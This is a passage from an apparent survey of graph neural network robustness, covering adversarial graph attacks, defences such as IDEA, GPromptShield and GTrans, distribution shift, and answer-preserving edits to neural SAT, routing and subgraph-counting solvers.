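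Once $C$ is known, $D$ gives no further information about $Y$. Given only the visible graph, it does. If two customers have the same impressive set of friends and one of them was part of an attack, the bank should expect a lower score from that one. A representation for which knowing $D$ still helps to predict $Y$ has therefore not isolated $C$. This leads to the objective

$$\max_\Phi\; I\big(\Phi(\hat G);Y\big)-\Big[I\big(Y;D\mid\Phi(\hat G)\big)+I\big(Y;D\mid\Phi(\hat G)_{\mathcal N}\big)\Big].$$

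$\Phi$ is the encoder that produces the representations, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The attacked graph $\hat G$ is the graph within the budget that minimises the first term.

The first term of IDEA's objective rewards accurate prediction. IDEA estimates the second term, the node objective, by training one classifier on a node's representation and another on both the representation and the attack domain. Training penalises the encoder if the extra information improves prediction. The third term, the structure objective, does the same with the representation of a sampled neighbour, which is used to predict the original node's label. This makes sense when neighbours tend to share a class, but it could be harmful on heterophilous graphs.

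During training, IDEA perturbs features the way FLAG does and edges the way EERM does. Another network sorts the attacked nodes into domains and is trained to make the domains as different as possible. This variety matters because invariant learning depends heavily on having varied environments, as Ma (2024) points out in *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning*.

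Tao and colleagues prove that IDEA can recover the true causal predictor and that this predictor is invariant across all attack domains. The proof assumes that the label is a linear function of $C$ plus noise, that training reaches the best value of the objective, that the training attacks are diverse enough, and that $C$ can still be worked out from the attacked graph. A strong attack might violate the last assumption, for example by deleting the only edges that revealed a customer's situation. The result also does not guarantee that a particular prediction will stay the same under every attack within a given budget, as a certificate would.

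### IDEA under ordinary and adaptive attacks

IDEA had the highest accuracy in every comparison on five datasets: Cora, Citeseer, OGB-Arxiv, and parts of a Reddit network and an Amazon product network. The table gives accuracy on the target nodes in Cora. In these tests, PGD, TDGIA and G-NIA inject new nodes, and the adaptive attack uses PGD with full knowledge of each model.

| Model | No attack, % | Nettack, % | PGD, % | TDGIA, % | G-NIA, % | Adaptive PGD, % |
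|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 83.0 | 44.2 | 20.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 |
| RGCN | 83.6 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 14.3 |
| FLAG | 85.8 | 84.8 | 60.2 | 57.2 | 64.8 | 36.7 |
| IDEA | 88.4 | 85.4 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 53.1 |

Testing only with ordinary attacks can be misleading. RGCN stayed near 80% against all of them but fell to 14.3% under the adaptive attack. IDEA also lost far more to the adaptive attack than to any other, but it remained clearly ahead of the other defences. It scored 44.4% on Citeseer, where FLAG came second with 31.1%, and 61.7% on Reddit, where RGCN came second with 57.5%. A stronger attack might lower IDEA's scores, because IDEA adds random noise to its representations, which can make a gradient attack less effective unless it averages over many draws.

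When MetaAttack poisoned Cora by changing up to 20% of its edges, IDEA's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.2%, while the GCN's fell from 83.6% to 61.6%. The invariance objectives seem to matter, since removing both while keeping the same adversarial examples reduced robustness more than any of Tao and colleagues' other ablations.

Tao and colleagues tested IDEA on structure attacks but not on natural shift. EERM, which uses a similar idea, was tested on natural shift but not on structure attacks. Tao and colleagues could have used OGB-Arxiv to test IDEA on later papers, but they split its nodes at random. IDEA's higher accuracy without an attack, 66.7% compared with the GCN's 65.3%, therefore does not show how it handles change over time. Its domains are also all kinds of attack on one graph, so a representation can be invariant across them and still depend on a pattern that disappears in another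 network.

### GPromptShield

More recent work has used both self-training and GOOD-AT's detectors to protect pre-trained models. In *GPromptShield*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) study graph prompts, which are small learned vectors added to the node features. These prompts adapt a pre-trained GNN to a new task with few labels while the GNN's weights stay fixed. If an attacker has edited the new graph, the prompts are trained on corrupted neighbourhoods.

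One version of GPromptShield gives separate prompts to nodes that an attack may have affected. It looks for nodes with few neighbours, nodes that differ from their neighbours, and nodes joined by an edge that a GOOD-AT detector flags. It changes the features of the nodes on a flagged edge instead of deleting the edge, although it also prunes edges between dissimilar nodes during tuning. The other version follows STRG and tunes the prompts on an MLP's most confident predictions.

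With five labels per class on Cora, GPF-plus, a standard prompt method, fell from 63.4% to 39.5% when MetaAttack changed 25% of the edges. The version with separate prompts stayed at 62.5%, and the self-training version went from 68.9% to 68.3%. These results use GraphMAE, which pre-trains a GNN to reconstruct masked features.

The detectors contributed little. Removing their prompt lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, but only by 1.1 points on average over all eight. Self-training also did better than separate prompts on the published adaptive graphs. With ten labels per class on Cora-ML, it scored 65.9% to 68.1% on four sets of graphs. The version with separate prompts scored 43.9% to 48.3%, and scored lower than GPF-plus on two of the four. Other researchers had made these graphs to defeat four older defences, so the attacks that Song and colleagues call adaptive were not designed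 against GPromptShield.

GPromptShield's theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The guarantee is that some set of prompts restores the model's clean output on an attacked graph, but the proof inverts a matrix with one row per node and one column per prompt. Only a square matrix has an inverse, so the proof would need as many prompts as nodes, and GPromptShield uses only a few.

### Genuine edges in a new period or network

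Like the similarity filters discussed earlier, a detector trained on attack edges may delete legitimate edges after a natural shift. GOOD-AT's detectors are trained on genuine edges from a single graph, so they may classify any edge that differs enough from those as an attack.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Song and colleagues ran the detectors on an unattacked graph from a later period or another network, and no other published study appears to have done so. Among GOOD-AT's experiments, the inductive test comes closest, but its nodes belong to the same network. Its results also start at an attack budget of 2.5%, with none for the unattacked graph, so even this test does not show how much harm false alarms do on new nodes.

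Older filters can lose substantial accuracy by removing genuine edges, even without any shift. In the 2023 experiments by Li and colleagues, GNNGuard scored 78.5% on clean Cora, compared with 83.6% for a plain GCN. When GNNGuard filtered only the training nodes' edges and kept all the test nodes' edges, it scored 82.6%. Most of its loss therefore came from removing genuine edges around the nodes it had to classify. GOOD-AT avoided this loss on clean Cora, but its detectors had trained on those same edges.

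The detectors could delete many more genuine edges after a shift. If they flagged 2% of Cora's 5,069 genuine edges and 20% of the edges in an equally large later graph, they would delete about 100 edges from Cora and 1,000 from the later graph, with no attack on either. To measure this effect, researchers could train the detectors on early papers in OGB-Arxiv, count the genuine edges they delete in later years, and compare the GCN's accuracy with and without the deletions. GOOD-AT would first have to work on a graph of that size.

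In *Revisiting Attack-caused Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how to find anomalous nodes, such as fraudsters. They used an adversarial attack to give the training and test sets different levels of heterophily, and report that their method was much more accurate and robust under this shift. Because the attack created the shift, the result does not show how the method would handle a natural one.

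## One test-time repair method tried on shift, corrupted features and attacks

Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled test graph itself to adjust the model or the data after training, so it does not need the examples of attack edges that GOOD-AT's detectors need to clean a graph. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, GTrans, in *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation*. GTrans repairs the graph and leaves the trained model unchanged. Jin and colleagues tested it under distribution shift, random features and an edge attack, a wider range than most studies of graph robustness cover. They reported gains from a fraction of a point to 43 points, but they configured the method differently for different kinds of damage.

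### How GTrans changes the test graph

GTrans freezes the GNN's weights and optimises the test graph instead. It adds a matrix $\Delta_X$ to the features and flips the edges marked in a second matrix, $\Delta_A$. Ideally it would minimise the classification loss on the test nodes, but that requires their labels. GTrans uses a contrastive loss in its place, which compares each node's vector with two altered versions:

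$$L_s = \sum_i \big(1-\cos(\hat z_i, z_i)\big) - \sum_i \big(1-\cos(\tilde z_i, z_i)\big).$$

Here $z_i$ is node $i$'s vector in the GNN's second-to-last layer. The vector $\hat z_i$ comes from a copy of the graph with half the edges deleted at random, and $\tilde z_i$ from a copy with the features shuffled among the nodes. The loss is low when deleting the edges barely changes a node's vector but shuffling the features changes it a lot. If $z_i$ has a cosine of 0.9 with $\hat z_i$ and 0.2 with $\tilde z_i$, the node contributes $0.1-0.8=-0.7$ to the loss. If the cosines are 0.6 and 0.5, it contributes $0.4-0.5=-0.1$. Without the second sum, GTrans could minimise the loss by giving every node the same vector.

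The search over edges is the PGD attack run in the opposite direction, lowering a loss instead of raising one:

$$\Delta_A \leftarrow \Pi\big(\Delta_A - \eta\nabla_{\Delta_A} L_s\big), \qquad \sum \Delta_A \le B.$$

As in the attack, the entries of $\Delta_A$ are fractions during the search, and the projection $\Pi$ keeps them within the budget $B$. GTrans then samples several discrete graphs and keeps the one with the lowest loss. To save computation, it considers only existing edges, so it can delete edges but not add any. It sets no budget for the feature changes.

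Jin and colleagues argue that repairing the data can correct errors that no change to the model could. In their example, two nodes from different classes have neighbourhood averages of 0.45 and 0.53, and one false edge makes both averages 0.45. No classifier that uses only the averages can separate the nodes, but deleting the edge restores the difference. The example shows that a good repair exists, but whether GTrans finds it without labels depends on the contrastive loss.

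### When a lower contrastive loss helps

Let $L_c$ be the classification loss on the test nodes, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between its gradient and that of $L_s$, both taken with respect to the graph. If the curvature of $L_c$ is at most $M$, one gradient step of size $\epsilon$ on $L_s$ changes $L_c$ by at most

$$-\epsilon\rho\,\|\nabla L_c\|\,\|\nabla L_s\| + \frac{\epsilon^2 M}{2}\|\nabla L_s\|^2.$$

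The first term is the benefit of moving partly in the right direction, and the second is the most that curvature can take away. The classification loss therefore falls whenever $\rho$ is positive and

$$\epsilon < \frac{2\rho\,\|\nabla L_c\|}{M\,\|\nabla L_s\|}.$$

If both gradients have length 1, $M$ is 10 and $\rho$ is 0.5, any step smaller than 0.1 helps.

Nobody can check this condition on a new, unlabeled graph, because $\rho$ depends on the test labels. Using the labels of one Cora test graph, Jin and colleagues found that the classification loss generally fell while $\rho$ was positive. The theorem also treats edges as continuous, and a lower loss does not always mean more correct predictions.

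The best loss also varied between datasets. A reconstruction loss, which rewards linked nodes for having similar vectors, raised a GCN's accuracy on later arXiv papers from 38.6% to 44.9%, more than the contrastive loss did. On Elliptic, the reconstruction loss lowered the F1 score from 50.9% to 49.3%, while the contrastive loss raised it to 55.9%.

### Later papers, other networks and artificial features

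To test GTrans under distribution shift, Jin and colleagues used the six datasets on which Wu and colleagues had tested EERM, a method that trains on edited copies of the graph. They also compared GTrans with Tent, a test-time method that adjusts a model's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. The table gives average scores with a GCN, measured by F1 for Elliptic, ROC-AUC for Twitch and accuracy for the other datasets.

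| Dataset | What changes | Ordinary training, % | Tent, % | EERM, % | GTrans, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGB-Arxiv | Time | 38.59 | 39.33 | Out of memory | 41.59 |
| Elliptic | Time | 50.90 | 51.71 | 53.96 | 55.88 |
| Twitch | Network | 59.89 | 59.46 | 59.85 | 60.42 |
| Facebook-100 | Network | 54.04 | 54.16 | 54.24 | 54.32 |
| Cora | Artificial features | 91.59 | 91.87 | 87.21 | 94.66 |
| Amazon-Photo | Artificial features | 93.79 | 94.03 | 94.05 | 94.13 |

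GTrans scored highest on all six datasets, but it gained only about half a point or less on Twitch, Facebook-100 and Amazon-Photo. EERM did worse than ordinary training on Cora. Its scores here are not directly comparable with those reported by Wu and colleagues, because Jin and colleagues used a GCN that normalises the adjacency matrix and Wu and colleagues did not.

The arXiv results by period show whether GTrans reduces the effect of the shift or just raises accuracy overall. The model was trained on papers from before 2011.

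| Papers from | Ordinary training, % | GTrans, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | 45.32 | 45.82 | 0.50 |
| 2014–2016 | 41.29 | 44.03 | 2.74 |
| 2016–2018 | 38.69 | 41.90 | 3.21 |
| 2018–2020 | 35.78 | 38.81 | 3.03 |

GTrans added half a point of accuracy in the period closest to training and about three points in each later one. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 2011–2014 to 2018–2020 from 9.5 points to 7.0. A general improvement would have raised accuracy in the earliest period by a similar amount, so this is fairly good evidence of greater robustness to shift over time. Few of the studies discussed so far report enough results to make this comparison.

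The results were less consistent with other architectures. Across four GNNs and six datasets, GTrans beat ordinary training in 20 of 24 cases. With GPR-GNN, EERM beat GTrans on both Twitch and Facebook-100. Jin and colleagues also tried adjusting the GCN's weights with the same contrastive loss, and under shift this worked about as well as adjusting the graph.

### Random features and AirGNN

The second experiment tested random corruption. Jin and colleagues replaced the features of 10% to 40% of the test nodes with random numbers from a normal distribution.

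The main competitor was AirGNN, which Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, designed for abnormal features. Many GNNs feed each node's original features back in at every layer through what are called residual connections. Liu and colleagues found that these connections improve accuracy but make the model much more vulnerable when the features are wrong. AirGNN therefore adapts the strength of the connection to each node. As *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks* (2022) proves, its layers carry out the steps of an optimisation that balances smoothness across edges against the penalty

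$$(1-\beta)\sum_i \|h_i - x_i\|,$$

where $x_i$ is the node's original feature vector, $h_i$ is its new one and $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the distance is not squared, moving one node ten units from its original features costs ten times as much as moving it one unit, not a hundred times. AirGNN can therefore abandon a few nodes' features almost entirely and rely on their neighbours, while changing ordinary nodes very little.

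With 30% of Cora's test nodes corrupted, GTrans raised the GCN's accuracy on all test nodes from 36.4% to 67.3%, a gain of 31 points. On the corrupted nodes alone, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 63.9%. Another table in the paper gives the starting accuracy as 44.29%, which would make the overall gain 23 points, but the paper reports the same figure for OGB-Arxiv, so it may be a copying error. GTrans matched or beat AirGNN on the four datasets tested. Repairing the corrupted Cora graph with GTrans also raised AirGNN's accuracy from 58.5% to 72.7%.

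Nearly all of GTrans's gain on Cora came from changing features. Changing only the features gave 67.4%, while changing only the edges gave 37.0%.

GTrans also used labels in this experiment. The corrupted graph was the training graph with some features replaced, so Jin and colleagues added the classification loss on the labelled training nodes to the contrastive loss. On Cora, the contrastive loss alone reached 48.7%, and the training loss alone reached 66.8%. Without labels, GTrans would have gained 12 points instead of 31. With a two-layer GCN, the training loss can adjust features only for nodes within two steps of a labelled node. Part of its benefit may therefore come from known labels influencing nearby nodes, much as in label propagation.

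### An edge attack on OGB-Arxiv

In the third experiment, Jin and colleagues attacked OGB-Arxiv with PR-BCD after training and compared GTrans with several existing models. One of them, Jaccard-GCN, deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. They chose its threshold at test time using the training and validation labels.

| Edges changed | GCN, % | Graph attention network, % | RGCN, % | Jaccard-GCN, % | GTrans, % |
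|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.47 | 64.56 | 61.55 | 65.01 | 66.29 |
| 15% | 38.04 | 58.96 | 55.91 | 61.83 | 64.40 |
| 25% | 19.58 | 55.86 | 52.76 | 59.17 | 62.95 |

At the largest budget, GTrans gained 43 points over the GCN and stayed nearly four points ahead of Jaccard-GCN, again using the training labels. The label-free version that Jin and colleagues tested under shift, which uses only the contrastive loss, scored 52.6%. It recovered 33 points but remained below both Jaccard-GCN and the graph attention network.

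### Why the gains differ so much

GTrans can only regain accuracy that the model has lost, and the three kinds of change removed very different amounts. The next table compares these losses, using approximate scores on undamaged data as the reference. The undefended models that Gosch and colleagues tested scored about 71% on OGB-Arxiv's standard split without an attack. Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026) report in *GFMate* that GTrans scores about 81% on the ordinary Cora graph. For later papers, the reference is the GCN's accuracy on papers from 2011–2014.

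| Test | Reference, % | After the change, % | With GTrans, % | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGB-Arxiv, 25% of edges attacked | 71 | 19.6 | 63.0 | 84% |
| Cora, 30% random features | 81 | 36.4 | 67.3 | 69% |
| OGB-Arxiv, later papers | 45.3 | 38.6 | 41.6 | 45% |

The gains look much more similar as shares of the loss. But the reference for later papers already includes some shift, so the true loss there is larger than measured and the share regained is smaller.

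The rest of the difference probably depends on whether the change can be undone. When PR-BCD changed 20% of OGB-Arxiv's edges, 99.9% of its changes were additions, so a method that can only delete edges could restore the original graph almost perfectly. Under natural shift, there is no original graph to restore, because the citations in a 2019 paper are genuine. Deleting some of them can at best make the paper easier for an old model to classify.

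GTrans came nowhere near a perfect restoration even under attack. It removed 77% of the false edges and 30% of all edges in the attacked graph. These counts are in thousands and include each edge once in each direction:

| | False edges deleted | Genuine edges deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GTrans | 355 of 463 (77%) | 478 of 2,315 (21%) |
| Jaccard-GCN | 345 of 463 (75%) | 678 of 2,315 (29%) |

GTrans deleted more genuine edges than false ones, but it removed slightly more false edges than Jaccard-GCN and 200,000 fewer genuine ones. The GCN evidently did not need many of its citations. Changing the features also helped. Under the 25% attack, accuracy was 60.2% when GTrans changed only the edges and 63.0% when it changed the features as well.

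The deletion budget mattered much more under attack than in the other tests. With 20% of edges attacked, raising the budget from 0.5% to 30% of the edges increased GTrans's accuracy from 56.7% to 63.5%. The same change raised accuracy on later papers from 40.5% to 41.7% and lowered accuracy with random features from 64.8% to 64.6%. A user who did not know what had damaged the graph could therefore have allowed 30% deletions on OGB-Arxiv and lost little accuracy. Attack detectors risk deleting genuine edges from a later graph. Such deletions did no visible harm here, though GTrans was also adjusting the features and may not have used its whole budget.

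### Missing cross-tests and the adaptive attack

The study does not show whether robustness to attack carries over to natural shift, because it tested EERM only under shift and Jaccard-GCN and RGCN only under attack. EERM might or might not have resisted PR-BCD, and it is equally unclear whether Jaccard-GCN would have kept its accuracy on later papers. EERM could not have run on OGB-Arxiv with the 32 GB of memory available, so testing every method under both conditions would require a smaller graph.

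All three experiments used GTrans, but its success in each is not transfer in the sense used here, because it repairs every test graph separately. Repairing an attacked graph does not help it repair a shifted one later. Jin and colleagues also changed the loss, the edge budget and the balance between feature and edge updates to suit the type of damage.

Among the undefended models, the graph attention network's advantage over the GCN under attack was a poor guide to the other tests. The attention network was 36 points more accurate than the GCN under the 25% attack, but only 2 points more accurate on later arXiv papers and slightly less accurate on Twitch and Facebook-100. With random features on Cora, it was far behind the GCN, at 21.2%. The PR-BCD attack was probably optimised against the GCN, which would explain why the GCN did much worse than every other model on the same attacked graph.

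Nothing in the paper suggests that the attack was designed with GTrans in mind. The code page, *Implementation of "Empowering Graph Neural Networks with Test-Time Graph Transformation"* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), offers attacked graphs for download, which is consistent with the attack having been finished before the repair began. The 62.95% is therefore accuracy under a non-adaptive attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues found this kind of result to be misleading for earlier defences.

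An adaptive attacker could calculate gradients through GTrans's 50 repair steps, or look for false edges that keep its loss low. A simpler option would be to delete genuine edges, which GTrans cannot restore, instead of adding false ones. Deleting edges is usually a weaker attack on a plain GCN than adding them, but Mujkanovic and colleagues' strongest attacks on GNNGuard relied on deletions more than most.

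### Test-time methods in 2026

Newer test-time methods have mostly stopped editing edges, and their designers have tested them on shift or random noise instead of attacks. *Avoiding Structural Pitfalls* describes changes to graph structure as complex and often suboptimal, and introduces GOAT, which adapts only node features. Adapting only features may be reasonable under natural shift, but under the 25% attack, a features-only version of GTrans scored four points lower than the full method.

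Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Finetuning*, present TTReFT, which changes neither the graph nor the model's weights. It selects the nodes about which the model is least certain and adjusts their hidden vectors:

$$\tilde h = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ has only 2 to 32 rows in these experiments, so the correction can move a vector in only a few directions. TTReFT hides some nodes' features, then trains $R$, $W$ and $b$ to reconstruct them from the rest of the graph and to make predictions more confident.

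Zhang and colleagues tested GTrans on five datasets, using GOOD's concept split by degree. TTReFT scored highest on all five, with 69.6% on OGB-Arxiv compared with 65.4% for Tent and 63.8% for GTrans. GTrans scored below Tent on every dataset, the reverse of what Jin and colleagues had found with a GCN. The comparison leaves out the unadapted model's score, so it does not show whether GTrans helped less than Tent or made the model worse.

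Zhang and colleagues did not run an attack. TTReFT's way of choosing nodes could be a weakness against attacks, because an attack can make a model confidently wrong about a node, an error TTReFT would be unlikely to correct.

Jiang and colleagues' method, GFMate, adapts a GNN pre-trained on several networks to one it has never seen, given a few labels per class. It represents each class by the average vector of its labelled nodes, then moves these averages and reweights the GNN's layers. GFMate also learns from the class each unlabelled node resembles least, because guessing the node's actual class would introduce many errors. With one label per class on Cora, the least similar class was wrong for the node 96.6% of the time. Using the unlabelled nodes raised accuracy from 54.6% to 59.7%.

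Jiang and colleagues also shuffled the features of up to half the test nodes and, separately, deleted up to half the edges attached to test nodes. Accuracy on Cora fell by less than a percentage point in both tests. On Citeseer it fell from 56.3% to 54.4% with shuffled features and to 51.6% with deleted edges. Both changes were random. A more basic difference from the PR-BCD attack on GTrans is that the edge test only removed genuine edges, while almost all the damage from PR-BCD came from adding false ones.

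## Logic, routing and subgraph counting, where the correct answer stays known

On a citation graph, an edit can change a node's correct label without anyone noticing, so a fair attack has to stay small. In logic, routing and counting problems, a researcher can prove or compute the right answer after an edit, such as whether a formula can be true, which route is shortest or how many triangles a graph contains. A wrong answer is therefore the model's error even when the edit is large. These tasks also rule out concept shift, because the same problem has the same answer wherever it comes from.

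### Edits to a formula

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. A formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations). The formula is true if every clause has at least one true literal.

*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) attacked NeuroSAT, a 2019 GNN that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. NeuroSAT represents each clause by one node and each variable by two literal nodes, one for the variable and one for its negation. An edge joins each literal to every clause that contains it. After 26 rounds of message passing, the model predicts the answer from votes computed at the literal nodes.

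Adding or removing an edge in this graph adds or removes a literal in the formula. Geisler and colleagues prove that three kinds of edit leave the answer unchanged.

- In a satisfiable formula with a known solution, the attacker may add and remove any literals, as long as every clause keeps one that the solution makes true.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker may remove literals, as long as no clause becomes empty. Each removal leaves fewer ways to satisfy a clause.
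- In an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker may add or change clauses, as long as some set of clauses that cannot all hold remains.

Take the formula

$$(v_1 \lor v_3) \land (v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \neg v_3),$$

which has the solution $v_1$ true, $v_2$ false and $v_3$ true. Its graph has six literal nodes, two clause nodes and five edges. Since $v_1$ satisfies both clauses, the attacker can keep it and change everything else, for example to

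$$(v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \neg v_3) \land (v_1).$$

That takes five changes to a formula with five literals, and the answer is still provably "satisfiable".

The rule is stricter than necessary. Removing $v_1$ from both clauses of the original formula leaves $(v_3) \land (v_2 \lor \neg v_3)$. The rule forbids this because the known solution no longer satisfies the formula, even though setting $v_2$ and $v_3$ to true does. Removing $v_2$ as well leaves $(v_3) \land (\neg v_3)$, which no assignment can satisfy.

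### Adding a city to a route

The travelling salesperson problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Suppose the shortest route is known, has length $C$ and goes directly from city $P$ to city $Q$. Visiting a new city $Z$ between them adds a detour of

$$d(P,Q) = \omega(P,Z) + \omega(Q,Z) - \omega(P,Q),$$

where $\omega$ is the distance between two cities. Geisler and colleagues prove that if every other pair of cities would give a longer detour, the new shortest route is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$.

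To see why, let $R$ and $S$ be the neighbours of $Z$ on any route through all the cities. Removing $Z$ and joining $R$ to $S$ leaves a route through the old cities, whose length is at least $C$. The full route is therefore at least $C + d(R,S)$ long, and this is at least $C + d(P,Q)$, the length of the old route with $Z$ inserted. If $P$ and $Q$ are 4 km apart and $Z$ is 2.1 km from each, the detour is 0.2 km, so a 10 km route becomes 10.2 km long. The attacker can move $Z$ to raise the model's loss as long as the condition holds.

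Both rules start from a known solution, which is hard to obtain for large problems. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (2022) designs attacks for cases where the optimum is unknown. One attack halves the length of selected edges. The shortest route cannot have become longer, so a solver that now returns a longer route than before must have done worse. This test also works on classical solvers, which provide no gradients.

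### How far the solvers fell

Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with 10 to 40 variables and attacked it with the same relaxed edge search that researchers use against graph defences. NeuroSAT correctly classified 79% of satisfiable formulas. When the attacker could edit 5% of the literals, one gradient step reduced this to 26% and the full attack reduced it to below 20%. Random edits of the same size reduced it only to 74%. The attacker could bring it below 50% by editing only 0.2% of the literals.

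Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and deleting literals made the model misclassify them in about 30% of cases. One explanation is that NeuroSAT predicts "satisfiable" only when it has found a solution, and unsatisfiable formulas have none.

The attack found weaknesses in NeuroSAT and did not make the formulas hard in general. Glucose, a classical SAT solver, took an average of 0.19 milliseconds to reject the unsatisfiable formulas before the attack deleted literals and 0.03 milliseconds afterwards. On satisfiable formulas, Glucose took about as long after the edits as before.

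The routing models were trained on small problems. DTSP predicts whether a route exists within a length limit set 2% above or below the optimum. When such a route existed, adding five cities made DTSP answer incorrectly in most cases. ConvTSP predicts which edges belong to the shortest route. On 20-city problems, adding five cities made its routes more than 2% longer than optimal. That is much milder than NeuroSAT's collapse, but farthest insertion, a simple rule that needs no training, comes within 2.3% of the optimum on unedited problems.

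### Adversarial training of NeuroSAT

Geisler and colleagues then trained NeuroSAT for ten more epochs with 5% of the training formulas attacked. They lowered the budget for satisfiable formulas to 1% of the literals, because stronger attacks during training harmed the model. For comparison, they trained a model on 10% more ordinary data. UNI3SAT and SATLIB are external benchmarks.

| Test formulas | Ordinary training, % | 10% more data, % | Adversarial training, % |
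|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| UNI3SAT | 86.0 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| SATLIB | 66.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by four to five points. It also raised accuracy by 2.6 points on the largest formulas, but by only 0.5 on formulas like the training ones. The drop from small to large formulas shrank from 24.7 points to 22.6, so the robustness seems to have transferred to a change in size, though only slightly. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the adversarially trained model received ten extra epochs, or 17% more training, while the other model received only 10% more. The effect was reversed on SATLIB, but scores there varied by several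 points between runs.

The model still misclassified almost half of the attacked formulas. Geisler and colleagues argue that, in principle, a solver need not give up accuracy to become robust. A solver that is always right makes no errors with or without an attack, and sound edits never cause a wrong answer to be scored as correct. Like Gosch and colleagues' theorem for an added node, this argument does not prove that a given network can become such a solver. SAT is also NP-complete, and exact solvers can need exponential time on hard instances.

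Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view of real networks in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*. They argue that no solver can do well on every type of problem, so a model of fixed capacity that generalises across distributions should always lose performance somewhere. The two positions are compatible because the earlier one concerns a model of unlimited capacity. Thyssens and colleagues tested models only on the distributions they were trained for, so their experiments do not measure this loss.

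### The budget as the severity of a shift

A sound edit always produces a valid problem, however many changes it makes. Geisler and colleagues therefore interpret the budget as the severity of a possible shift between training and use. If that were right, attack results would predict how a solver performs on new problems.

Sound edits keep the label correct, which is one condition of the earlier bound on shifted risk, but the new problems may still lie outside the budget. For example, the three edits cannot turn a formula with 40 variables into one with 200, however large the budget, because none of them adds a variable.

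The size of a change is also a poor predictor of how much it lowers accuracy. Attacking 5% of the literals (with 25% extra clauses in some unsatisfiable formulas) reduced NeuroSAT's overall accuracy from 89.1% to 50.0%, while random edits on the same scale left it at 86.4%. Accuracy was still 81.1% on formulas with 50 to 100 variables, which no permitted edit can produce. An attack finds the worst formula near each test formula, and problems from a new source may include few such formulas.

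A distribution shift can make the task easier. Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025), in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, trained NeuroSAT on random formulas with about 4.7 clauses per variable, near the ratio at which such problems are hardest. It scored 95.5% at that ratio, 97.6% at a ratio of 3.5 and 99.4% at 6.

Most of their other shifts reduced accuracy sharply. Models trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables scored 93% to 96% on new formulas of that size, 65% to 74% on formulas with 40 to 100 variables, and 54% to 59% on formulas with 100 to 200, where guessing would give 50%. On other families of problems, such as colouring a graph or finding groups of fully connected nodes, they averaged 65% to 69%.

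Fu and colleagues also tested, in effect, answer-preserving edits made without an adversary. A classical solver derives extra clauses as it works, and adding them to a formula does not change whether it is satisfiable. NeuroSAT trained on formulas with these clauses scored 99.9% on random formulas that also had them and 50.0% on random formulas without them. The model had evidently come to depend on the added clauses, so a change that preserves every answer can greatly reduce accuracy even if nobody chose it to fool the model.

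GNNs do better on larger problems when they run for more rounds. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) reports that GNNs given more computation at test time can generalise beyond their training distribution, although they cannot compete with classical solvers on real-world problems. However, *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) finds that NeuroSAT and the similar QuerySAT perform clearly worse outside their training distribution.

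### Counting small patterns

An ordinary message-passing GNN cannot count triangles in a graph whose nodes have no features. In a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles, every node has two neighbours, so all nodes receive the same messages and the GNN gives both graphs the same output. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Campi, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) studies two more powerful architectures. In theory, PPGN (2019) can count any pattern of three nodes, and I²-GNN (2023) any pattern of four.

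The correct count is easy to update after an edit. A pattern can appear or disappear only if it contains both ends of the changed edge, so the attacker needs to recount only the nodes nearby:

$$C(\tilde G) = C(G) + C(\tilde G_S) - C(G_S).$$

Here $C$ is the number of copies of the pattern, and $G_S$ and $\tilde G_S$ are the neighbourhood before and after the edit. For example, if two unlinked nodes share three neighbours, linking them creates exactly three triangles.

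At each step, the attack makes the single edit that increases the model's error most. It succeeds if the rounded prediction changes from right to wrong and the error more than doubles. Campi and colleagues ran it on random graphs with 30 nodes in three communities, with budgets from 1% to 25% of the average number of edges. They summarised the success rates as an area between 0 and 1, where 1 means every attack succeeds even at the smallest budget.

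In a separate experiment without attacks, they trained the same architectures on 10-node graphs in which each pair of nodes is linked with probability 0.3, then raised the probability to 0.8 for testing. The table gives the average error under this shift, with the error relative to the correct count in brackets. A chordal cycle is a ring of four nodes with one diagonal.

| Pattern | PPGN, attack success | I²-GNN, attack success | PPGN, error under shift | I²-GNN, error under shift |
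|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.18 | 0.20 | 2.98 (4%) | 3.25 (4%) |
| 4-cycle | 0.95 | 0.88 | 5.40 (117%) | 2.16 (45%) |
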